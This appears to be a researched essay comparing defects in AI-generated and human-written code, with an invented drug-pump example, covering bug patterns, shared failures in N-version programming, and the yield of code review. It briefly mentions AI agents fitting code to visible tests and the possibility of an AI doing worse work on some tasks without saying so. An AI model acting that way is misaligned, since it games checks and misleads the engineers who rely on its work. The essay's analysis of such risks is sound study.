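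Static analysis misses most semantic errors, so researchers also read faulty programs. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted 333 of them into ten patterns. The programs came from Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, which are now obsolete, but the patterns are still useful. Gao, Tahir and colleagues reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2026) and found that most of the bug categories also occur in human code. About 85% of the studies tested GPT models and fewer than 10% tested Claude or Gemini, so the survey is weak evidence of how often the newest models make each error.

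Misreading the task was the most common pattern, occurring in 21% of the faulty programs. In one case, the task was to convert a number to text using a given alphabet, but PanGu-Coder's code used the number as a position in the alphabet and returned the character there. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) also found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially common.

The requirements for a drug pump might limit a patient to 40 mg in any 24 hours, while the code resets the running total at midnight. A patient could then receive 40 mg at 11 p.m. and another 40 mg soon after midnight. Compilers and static-analysis tools would accept this code, and it would pass a test that covers one calendar day. A test that runs past midnight would expose the error, but only if its author had read the requirement correctly.

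People misread requirements too. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found models' misreadings and missing cases hard to diagnose and similar to developers' own mistakes. Current models may misread less often. In *Between the Commits*, the user of a 2026 Claude model had to correct misunderstandings much less often than users in an earlier collection of coding chats. This evidence is weak because it comes from one user and one project.

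Missing corner cases came second, at 15%. Codex wrote a function to recognise a computer's own address that checked three standard forms but not the machine's actual name. A brake controller could have a similar gap in its calculation of wheel slip:

```c
slip = (car_speed - wheel_speed) / car_speed;
```

This works until the car stops and the program divides by zero. Some static-analysis tools can warn about the division, but they can't detect that the code ignores a sensor state listed only in the specification. Tests find such a gap if someone thinks to include the case. Humans often leave out cases too, and missing branches made up 18% of the bugs that maintainers fixed in the projects Paina and colleagues studied. Current models still make this error. The Claude-written program in *Between the Commits* lost some values because it couldn't decode certain jump tables, which are lists of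 places a program can jump to.

### Functions and packages that don't exist

AI models sometimes call functions that don't exist. Codex called one named `find_path_to_glob` without defining it. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) describes a model that tried to sort a Python tuple with a method that only lists have. Code for a pump might call `emergency_stop()` when the motor's software has only `halt()`.

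In C, a call to a function that doesn't exist normally stops the program from building. Python may not report the mistake until the line runs, which could be during the first blockage if the call is in the code that handles a blocked tube. Type checkers can find many such calls earlier. Programmers misremember names too, but Gao and colleagues consider invented functions and libraries a problem particularly relevant to AI.

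Invented packages are more dangerous because an attacker can create them. A package is a bundle of code that a program downloads from a public registry. If a model keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it, a technique called slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on 199,840 Python and JavaScript generations. According to a conference listing from OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security group, the models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Commercial models had about the same rate in 2024, when the rate for open models was 21.7%. All five models had 104 invented names in common.

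Miscounting can make models seem to invent package names more often than they do. An earlier version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* wrongly counted 26 correct import statements among the names that all the models had invented, because the name a program imports can differ from the name of its package. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), failing to allow for Python's standard library would have raised the average rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Some of those models were very small, which helps to explain the high rate. Retrieving relevant information for the model before it answered cut the rate to 11.5%.

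Attackers have registered few of the invented package names so far. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of them, and publishing the list made no detectable difference. But at least 23 packages that the models suggested had previously contained malware, and after the tests someone published malware under another invented name. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. A pump maker can avoid most of the risk by allowing only libraries it has already examined, including in the scripts that build and test the product.

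### Code fitted to the tests

Sometimes a model writes code that works for the example in its instructions and little else. Codex received a description of a function for polygons, illustrated with a four-sided one, and wrote code that worked only for four sides. In a pump, the specification might use a drug given at 0.1 mg per kilogram as its example:

```c
dose_mg = weight_kg * 0.1;
```

The code compiles and passes the example, but it calculates the wrong dose for every drug with a different rate. Some analysis tools flag unexplained numbers like 0.1, and tests with other drugs would reveal the error, as long as the AI couldn't see those tests while writing the code.

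Programmers under pressure also write code to satisfy a test. An AI agent can rerun the visible tests and change its code until they all pass, so it has many chances to fit the code to those tests. In the 2024 classification, fitting code to the prompt was less common than misreading the task or missing a case. None of the studies here gives a rate for current models.

### Omitted error handling

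Another common omission is code for when something goes wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a ChatGPT function that swaps two items in a list without handling positions outside the list. A pump might have this code:

```c
read_flow(&rate);
set_motor(rate);
```

If `read_flow` reports failure through its return value and leaves `rate` unchanged, the motor keeps running on an old reading. Static-analysis tools can flag some ignored return values. A test that disconnects the sensor would show the effect, but ordinary tests with a working sensor would not.

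Neither people nor AI models are consistently better at checking for errors and unusual conditions. Among the four sources of C code that Improta and colleagues compared, DeepSeek had by far the most findings related to checks, including 17,010 unchecked return values. In Python, however, the human code had 13,157 security findings for poor checks on unusual conditions, compared with 1,539 for ChatGPT and 528 for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 probably omits fewer checks than the older models did, since its functions are closer to human code in length and defect profile, but confirming this would require tests of what those functions do.

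### Explanations that don't match the code

A comment can be wrong even when it sounds certain:

```c
/* Stop if there is no reading for 2 seconds */
if (age_ms > 20000) stop_motor();
```

This code waits 20 seconds, which doesn't match its comment. The compiler ignores the comment, and few analysis tools compare a comment's meaning with the code. A timing test would reveal the error only if the tester took the expected value from the requirement rather than the code. People leave misleading comments too, often because they change the code and forget to update the comment.

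Current models still give wrong explanations. *Between the Commits* checked Claude's statements to its user against the code and other project records. Simple factual statements were accurate 94% of the time, explanations of how existing code worked 91%, and diagnoses of problems 89%. Between a fifth and a quarter of full responses contained at least one error. The statements came from conversational replies, so the rates may not apply to code comments.

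In one case, Claude told the user that a missing file was in its own protected workspace. It then ran the same command there and got the same "file not found" error, because every attempt to create the file had failed. A wrong explanation like this could lead a pump engineer to repair the wrong part of the program.

### Duplicated logic

AI agents also seem more likely than people to write a function that does much the same thing as one already in the program. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) compared new functions with existing ones in 617 pull requests from one Python project. They scored each pull request by its closest match in meaning, and the average score was 0.287 for AI agents and 0.153 for people. If the agents added more functions per pull request, that could explain some of the gap, because each added function is another chance of a close match.

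Duplicated code matters because a programmer may correct one copy and miss the other. If a pump's software has two functions for converting drug units, fixing an error in one leaves it in the other. People often copy and paste code, which tools can detect by matching text. Huang and colleagues argue that AI agents tend to repeat the same logic in different words, which those tools often miss.

### Errors people make more often

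Human C code had more memory-safety findings per function than the older models' code. C lets a program write beyond the space reserved for its data, as in this example:

```c
int reading[60];
for (i = 0; i <= 60; i++) reading[i] = 0;
```

The loop writes 61 values into 60 places, and the extra zero may overwrite something important, such as a dose limit. Compilers and analysis tools catch many simple cases, and tests run with tools that monitor memory use can find others. The human C code had 29,164 possible overflows of this general kind, which made up half of its security findings, compared with 14,231 to 22,454 for each of the three models.

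Per thousand lines, however, people had fewer possible overflows, at about 3.9 against 4.1 to 8.5 for the models. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote longer functions, had about as many memory-safety findings as people.

The AI code also had more findings for race conditions, in which the result depends on the order of events. For example, one part of a pump's program might check that the flow rate is safe, and another might change it before the motor starts. Testing can easily miss this because the error appears only when the timing is exactly wrong. All three older models had more of these findings in C than people did, and Claude had 18 on the selected tasks, compared with 9 for people.

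Fatigue and inattention cause other human errors, such as writing `set_infusion(volume, rate)` when the function expects the rate first. The compiler accepts the call if both values have the same type, but a test that checks the delivered rate should catch the mistake. The code studies don't record whether programmers were tired, so they can't show how many errors fatigue causes. Models don't get tired, but Improta and colleagues cite research showing that code-completion models reproduce simple one-line bugs of the kind people write.

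### Errors fixed before anyone else sees them

*Between the Commits*, published in September 2026, counts pre-commit errors in the history of Extractor, a program for recovering data formats from Apple software. Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of the program and a test suite of about the same size, following 678 instructions from a user.

Candidate errors came from a search of Claude's session records for a failed test, followed by an edit and then a passing run of an overlapping test. In some cases, Claude had deliberately broken working code to confirm that a test would fail. Another AI session separated these from the real errors, and a person checked every case it classed as an error.

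In 15 of 105 pieces of work (14%), Claude fixed an error before committing the code. Four of these errors were in the program and eight were in new tests. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the program correctly but forgotten to update an existing test, as people also do.

If Claude misread a requirement and wrote both the code and its test from that misreading, the test would pass and the search would miss the error. Some session records had also disappeared before anyone saved them. More than half of the errors the search did find were in the tests, which is a good reason not to rely on the AI's own tests to determine whether a pump's code is correct.

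The committed code allows a rough comparison with people. Excluding housekeeping, 10% to 14% of Extractor's commits responded to a problem, while the median share of corrective commits across 7,557 GitHub projects was 20%. But Extractor was only weeks old and had few users to report bugs, so the lower share doesn't show that Claude made fewer mistakes.

An AI could also do worse work on some kinds of task without saying so, and a statistical model that treats errors as random would not cover that case.

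## Errors that separate AI-written programs share

Two AI-written programs can each fail less often than a human-written one and still be poor backups for each other, because both may fail on the same input. An average defect rate doesn't show whether they do. Shared failures matter when one model writes code for many products, and even more when it writes both a pump's main program and its backup.

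### What a backup is worth

Suppose a pump uses two programs to calculate every dose and stops with an alarm if their answers differ. Each program is wrong on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more or less likely, both are wrong on 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 of inputs, or one in 100 million. If they share one defect and have no others, both are wrong on the same one input in 10,000. When their wrong answers agree, no alarm sounds and the second program adds no protection.

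Even a small overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of having a backup program. Suppose the main program and its backup each fail on one input in 10,000. If the backup is wrong on just 1% of the inputs that the main program gets wrong, both fail on one input in a million, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. A coincident failure occurs when two or more separately written programs fail on the same input, and the programs' individual failure rates alone are not enough to calculate how often this happens.

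N-version programming runs several separately written programs and compares their answers. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two early uses. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnects if its two programs disagree, and a railway system in Gothenburg turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. A system that can't safely stop needs at least three programs so it can follow the majority.

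### Why hard inputs defeat several programs

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why. They consider all the programs that a population of programmers might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is the failure rate of a program picked at random. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

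P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if a program is equally likely to fail on every input. Some inputs are almost always harder than others, so pairs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

One in 1,000 of the pump's dose requests might be for a newborn with an unusually low weight. If 10% of programs get these requests wrong and every program gets the rest right, the average failure rate is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, as before. But two programs both fail on 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 of requests, or one in 100,000. That is a thousand times the rate we would expect if the programs failed independently, even though nobody copied anyone else's code.

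Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting, assuming a population of programs with an average failure rate of two in 10,000 and a few inputs much harder than the rest. It took 17 programs to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently. Adding programs can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a vote of three fails on it 64.8% of the time.

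The formula also works for AI if the programs a model might write replace those a population of programmers might write. If a model nearly always makes the same mistake on some input, θ is close to 1 there, and a second program from that model hardly helps. When the two programs come from different sources, the product of the sources' θ values replaces θ². The programs can then fail together less often than independent programs would, if one source tends to succeed where the other fails. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) credits this extension to Littlewood and Miller.

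### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in an experiment published in 1986. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately in Pascal, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a trusted program.

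Six of the 27 programs never failed. The average was 702 failures per million inputs, but the median was only 97, because one program failed 9,656 times and accounted for about half of the total. At least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

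About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the specification required programs to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. Several students checked only whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that it is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the shared faults. Shared teaching couldn't fully explain them either, because all the common faults they had analysed affected programs from both universities.

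Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults differ. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* notes that apparently unrelated mistakes, sometimes in different parts of the programs, also led to failures on the same inputs. A team that searches two programs only for identical mistakes can therefore miss some of the failures they share.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, objected that the students' casual process had caused the result. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments that reported failure rates. Results from a NASA experiment with 20 programs were also inconsistent with independent failures. Almeida and colleagues cite later work by Cai and others in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner development greatly reduced coincident failures.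 The critics may therefore be right that a good process reduces coincident failures, but a team can't assume that its process has eliminated them.

### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI agents. They used 23 models, run through five coding tools, and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), giving 69 configurations with one attempt each. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

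The study found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the tool often made no difference. The pairwise results imply that 16 programs (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. The published totals are consistent with two more programs failing on those inputs as well as others, which would bring the total to 18 of the 48 programs.

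The main cause was that many agents calculated the wrong circle. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. These agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake could report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2 when they do.

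Single programs averaged 387.44 failures per million inputs, and majority votes of three programs averaged 130.99. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Almost all of the improvement came from outvoting failures that no other program shared. If 18 programs failed on the 419 shared inputs, an average program's 387 failures include about 157 on those inputs and 230 elsewhere. Voting removed nearly all of the 230, about nine-tenths of which came from one program with 10,469 failures. On the shared inputs, voting reduced the average only from 157 to 131.

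Testing could have achieved more than voting here, since 27 of the 48 programs had no failures. A company with a trusted reference program and a million test inputs could have picked one of those 27 programs. Voting is more useful when no such reference exists, but then the company can't tell how many errors its three programs share.

### Human and AI rates compared

Because the two experiments used the same specification, they allow a rare direct comparison of failure rates instead of defect counts.

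| | 27 students, 1986 | 48 AI programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with no failures | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Mean failures per million inputs, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures per million, both programs in a pair | 13 | 57 |
| Mean failures per million, majority of three | 37 | 131 |

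The AI programs failed about half as often as the students' programs. Without the worst program in each group, the ratio is similar, at 173 failures per million against 358. Ron and colleagues' account of the earlier experiment implies that only three of the students' programs were free of failures, which would make the gap look wider, but the original results list six.

AI-written programs fail less often than human-written ones individually, but more often in groups. The figure of 37 for three human-written programs comes from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000), which calculated that voting reduced the students' failure rate 19-fold. Voting reduced the AI programs' failure rate only threefold. Knight and Leveson's counts of inputs that defeated two, three or more programs work out to 13 joint failures per million for an average pair. Eighteen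 AI programs failed on the same 419 inputs, which works out to about 57 per million, compared with about 0.1 if they had failed independently.

The count of 429 coincident failures obscures this, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which 18 fail. By that count, the AI programs seem closer to independence than the students' programs, with 3.7 times the expected number of coincident failures compared with about ten times for the students. The rate for pairs is the relevant measure for someone choosing two programs at random to put in a pump.

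There are good reasons not to treat "half the human rate" as a general result:

- The programmers were students, and 21 of them had less than a year's experience outside their degree programmes. Shape of Code points out that later studies with human subjects had much lower error rates.
- The specification has been public for decades. The models may have seen it, or discussions of its difficulties, during training.
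- The students all wrote in Pascal and the agents used three languages. The two teams also used different reference programs and generated their test inputs separately.
- Ron and colleagues excluded 21 of the 69 AI attempts without giving the agents a chance to fix them, so the AI rate describes only the programs that succeeded first time. Very few of the students' programs failed their acceptance test.

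The failure rates of human-written programs also depend heavily on operating conditions. Littlewood and colleagues report results for the NASA programs in six states of a system with simulated sensor failures. The average rate ranged from 38 to 28,928 failures per million inputs, and voting reduced it by a factor of two to 64.

The reversal for pairs is less certain than it looks in the table, because it depends almost entirely on one mistake about circles. A specification without that trap could give a different result. The choice of agent also mattered, as all 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures.

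### Voting across 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found shared failures, using many more tasks but weaker models. The researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests, then ran them on about 30 more tests per problem. A program, or a majority vote of several, counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

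Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote of three prevented 43 failures for every 100 it would have prevented if the programs had failed independently. The ratio was almost the same for a vote of five.

| How the three programs were chosen | Share of the potential gain achieved |
|---|---|
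| Same model | 0.27 |
| Different models | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, while asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. Even so, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and at most 0.97 when combined with another model.

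Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. That is a bad sign for a pump, where a backup matters most when a patient's weight or a drug's concentration is extreme. Programs that failed on different tests also often had the same underlying error. For one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs ignored how the values were arranged on a grid.

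It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found more overlap among accurate models, and also among models from the same developer. The results may not conflict, because the 2025 paper measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Nogueira and colleagues' evidence is closer to the pump's problem, but they didn't test the largest models.

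### One model in many products

The same overlap appears when a model writes different products. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, examined 1,050 programs from six models. Each model tended to repeat the same security weaknesses when it built similar features, even in unrelated kinds of application and after the researchers reworded the request. Static analysis flagged these weaknesses, but a confirmed weakness in one product would be a good reason to look for it in the model's other products.

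Switching to another supplier's model may not avoid the problem. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received identical prompts for small automation programs and produced the same classes of vulnerability. Only three vulnerabilities appeared in one model's code alone. *Broken by Default* (2026) suggests that shared training data is a cause. Public C code rarely guards against overflow when it calculates how much memory to request, and the models seem to have learned to leave the guard out. Explicitly telling the models to write secure code improved the results by only 4 percentage points on average.

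A pump company that counts defects in ten modules written by one model learns less than it would from ten modules written by separate teams. It may count one mistake ten times, or miss a mistake that happens not to matter in those ten.

### Pairing a person with an AI

The most promising backup for an AI-written program may be a human-written one. Almeida and colleagues compared programs from 14 models with programs that people submitted to an online programming contest before AI coding tools existed. They measured how much less often both programs in a pair failed than a single program did. To compare sources fairly, they removed the worst programs from each source until the average failure rates matched.

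On one problem, with an average failure rate of one in 10,000, pairing two human-written programs reduced failures 168-fold, pairing two AI-written programs reduced them 3,345-fold, and pairing one of each reduced them 6,342-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been 10,000-fold. On a second problem, with an average failure rate of one in 100,000, the reductions were 212-fold for human pairs, 119-fold for AI pairs and 407-fold for mixed pairs, compared with 100,000-fold under independence. The exact figures are fragile, because at such low rates a single remaining fault can dominate the average, but mixed pairs did best in almost all of the comparisons.

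The third problem shows that a whole group of models can fail together. Human-written programs did reasonably well, but AI-written programs failed often on nearly every test. Almeida and colleagues think a detail such as the required output format was probably the cause. If two AI-written programs contained the same misreading of a requirement, their outputs would match, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

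A company can't assume that its programmers' code differs from an AI's as much as those contestants' code did, because most embedded development teams now use AI assistants. If the programmers writing the backup use the model that wrote the main program, both programs may contain the model's mistakes. To get the benefit of pairing an AI-written program with a human-written one, the company would need its programmers to write the backup without AI assistance.

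### A baseline for pairs of programs

A company that relies on a main program and a backup should compare AI-written pairs with human-written pairs. At the rates in the two missile experiments, a single AI-written program would fail 387 times per million, which meets the human baseline of 702. But both programs in an AI-written pair would fail together 57 times per million, which misses the human baseline of 13. The team could make this comparison for the pump by running both programs of each pair on the same inputs, including many extreme ones, and counting the inputs on which both are wrong.

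A team shouldn't estimate how often two programs fail together by multiplying their failure rates, because that assumes the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify this assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems require. If the only evidence is that each program fails on one input in 10,000, the team can safely claim only that both fail together on at most one input in 10,000. It can claim a lower rate only as far as tests of the two programs together support it. An AI that reviews or tests code may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote it, so the team shouldn't assume its approval is independent evidence.

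A backup that does a different job avoids some of this overlap. A separate circuit that limits the total volume per hour doesn't calculate a dose, so it can't repeat an error in the dose formula. But it misses wrong doses below the limit, and for those the pump still depends on the two programs not making the same mistake.

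## How many defects human review finds

In the earlier example, the pump company could accept the AI's dose module if one more review found at least 40% of the defects left in it. In published results, reviews of human-written code have found anywhere from under 10% to over 90% of the defects, partly because people use "review" to mean very different amounts of work.

### A formal inspection, step by step

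Most formal inspections follow an IBM procedure that Fagan (1976) detailed in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. Four people usually take part. The moderator runs the inspection and is a trained programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The others are the designer, the coder, and a tester. If one person did two of these jobs, a programmer who does similar work fills the empty role.

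An inspection of new code then has four steps:

1. **Preparation.** Each person studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. They also look at which types of error recent inspections found most often, and at checklists of clues to them.
2. **Meeting.** A reader paraphrases the code aloud, at about 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic and every branch. When someone spots an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reader moves on. Nobody discusses solutions, because Fagan thought a team works best with one aim at a time. Meetings stop after two hours, when people start to miss more.
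3. **Rework.** The coder fixes every recorded error, which takes about 16 hours per thousand lines.
4. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks that the coder has resolved every issue. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

At these rates, each inspector of the pump's 5,000-line dose module would need 40 hours of preparation and 33 hours of meetings, spread over 17 sessions. Four inspectors would spend about 290 hours in total before anyone fixed a defect. Fagan's rates are for systems programming, but inspectors of one business application worked four to six times as fast.

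### What a pull-request review leaves out

Today most teams use a lighter process. The author submits a change, a tool displays the altered lines, and a colleague comments on them when convenient. The author revises the change until the colleague approves it. This process usually has no assigned roles, meeting or set reading rate. *Modern Code Review*, a study of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, found that the median change altered only 24 lines and that fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer.

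A small change is easier to read carefully, but the dose module might arrive as 200 small changes. Each could look correct to its reviewer even if two made conflicting assumptions about units, and nobody would have to read the whole finished module.

It is less clear how much teams lose by dropping the inspection meeting. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy et al., 1997) reported that reviewers first found 30% of the defects at the meeting. An earlier study it cites, of 50 design inspections, put the figure at about 5%.

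### Estimating yield when nobody knows the total

There are three ways to estimate how many defects the reviewers missed. The invented pump example can illustrate them. Its reviewers found 24 of the 40 defects present before the review, a true yield of 60%.

The company could also plant defects. If it seeds the module with ten and the reviewers find six, the estimated yield is 60%, and the 24 real defects they found imply a total of 40 real defects. This works only if the planted defects are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reusing real mistakes is one way to achieve that. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies inspection statistics to a mathematical problem, describes two experiments by Briand and others on four requirements documents. The experimenters put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document. People had made these defects while writing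 the document or detected them later in development.

A company can also estimate the share of defects that review found by waiting and counting the ones that turn up later. Some never turn up, so Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treat the resulting yield as an upper bound. The estimate also comes too late to help the company decide whether to ship.

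Capture-recapture gives an answer on the day of the review. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch and see how many marked fish appear in the next. Suppose one reviewer of the dose module finds 20 defects and another, working separately, finds 8, of which 4 are also on the first reviewer's list. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 20, or a fifth. If that reviewer finds a fifth of all defects, the 8 finds imply a total of 40. In general, when reviewers find n₁ and n₂ defects and have m in common:

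estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together they found 20 + 8 − 4 = 24 different defects, so the estimated yield is 60%. The Chapman formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, is a version for small numbers that also works when the lists don't overlap. Here it gives a total of about 37 defects.

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a defect the first reviewer missed as one the first reviewer found. If 20 of the 40 defects are obvious and 20 are too subtle for either reviewer to find, each reviewer might find 10 obvious ones, with 5 in common. The formula then gives a total of 20 and a yield of 75%, when the true yield is 15 out of 40, or 38%. The opposite error occurs if one reviewer checks arithmetic and the other checks alarms. Their lists will hardly overlap, so the formula will give a high count of missed defects even if the reviewers found nearly all of them.

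More elaborate models relax the assumption. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) classifies them by whether they allow for some defects being harder to find and some people being better at finding them. These models need more reviewers, though. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum for a usable estimate, which rules out nearly all pull requests. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture on their industrial inspections and abandoned it, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects.

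### Yields on record

Fagan reported that inspections found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development of one systems programming project. He also reported on a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections there found 38 errors per thousand statements, testing found another 8, and no more appeared in six months of use, so inspections found 82% of the known errors. Both figures combine a design inspection with a code inspection, so the code inspection alone found a smaller share. Fagan also warned that IBM's results were not representative of every situation.

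*A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) collects later figures for the share of defects found. They range from 8.5% to 92.7%, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. The highest figure, for the Space Shuttle software, adds the 85.4% of defects found by inspections before a build to the 7.3% found by other inspections. The lowest comes from an experiment in which people read with a checklist for less than two hours. Wagner gives every figure equal weight, whether it describes one short experiment or a company's average, so the median is only a rough guide to industrial practice.

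The most relevant case for a pump maker is a safety-critical program of about 1,500 lines, whose quality records Bloomfield and Guerra studied. Its design and code reviews found at most 29% to 32% of the faults, while the industry figures Bloomfield and Guerra had collected for code review were 70% to 90%. They suggest that the reviews may have lacked rigour or that real-time software is hard to review.

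Programmers who reviewed their own designs in Personal Software Process courses found 53% of the defects they had introduced during design, according to *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016).

| Review | Yield | How researchers estimated the total |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, all inspections, in Wagner | 92.7% | Company records |
| Aetna, design and code inspections, in Fagan | 82% | Tests and six months of use |
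| IBM, design and code inspections, in Fagan | About 67% | Errors reported during development |
| Hewlett-Packard, typical inspections, in Wagner | 60–70% | Not stated |
| Programmers' own design reviews, in *Quality Is Free* | 53% | Programmers' logs |
| Code reading experiments by Basili and Selby, in Wagner | 36–59% | Known defects |
| Safety-critical project, in Bloomfield and Guerra | At most 29–32% | Faults found later |
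| Checklist reading for under two hours, in Wagner | 8.5% | Known defects |

A reasonable estimate is that one careful code review finds 30% to 60% of the defects. The pump company needs its reviewers to find 40%, which is within that range, so it can't assume they will and has to measure how many they find.

Two large NASA collections, often cited as evidence that inspections work, count the defects found but not those missed. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds NASA's planetary spacecraft, but only 34 were of source code. The average inspection took five people and 28 staff hours to cover 35 pages, and found 4 major defects and 13 minor ones. Finding and fixing a defect took 1.6 hours, whereas a then-recent project at the laboratory had spent 5 to 17 hours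 fixing each one during formal testing. This is a good reason to inspect early, but inspections that missed nine out of ten defects could have produced the same averages.

In these data, code inspections found about three times as many defects per page as audits by a single reviewer. The auditors should have had more defects to find, because all the code they reviewed was new, compared with less than half of the inspected code.

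*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) covers 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects. Inspections with the recommended number of participants found 14 defects on average, and the rest found 7. But those with the recommended number found fewer defects per page and per hour of effort, so their higher totals may reflect longer documents more than better reviewing.

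### People and code matter more than procedure

The Porter experiment tested whether the form of an inspection affects what it finds. For 18 months, the researchers followed a team at Lucent Technologies that was writing a 55,000-line compiler for telephone switches. For each of 88 code inspections, they randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four), whether one team or two would inspect the code, and whether a second team had to wait until the author had repaired the defects the first team found. They also drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

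Teams of four reviewers found no more defects than teams of two, and adding a second team made no significant difference. The researchers stopped single-reviewer inspections early because they found the fewest defects, which fits the poor results of single-reviewer audits at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Together, these results suggest that a second reviewer adds a good deal and a fourth adds very little.

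A second paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), attributed about half of the variation in the number of defects found to the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers. Team size, the number of teams and the repair rule together accounted for about 2%. The code's author probably mattered too, but each author had written particular parts of the compiler, so the analysis couldn't separate the effect of the author from that of the part.

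Some of this is unsurprising, since bigger or harder code has more defects to find. But the two reviewers were assigned to code at random, so their influence is evidence about yield. If a pump company had its best reviewer read the AI's module and an average one read the programmers' module, it could find more defects in the AI's code for that reason alone, so the same people should review both.

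### Reading speed and the size of the change

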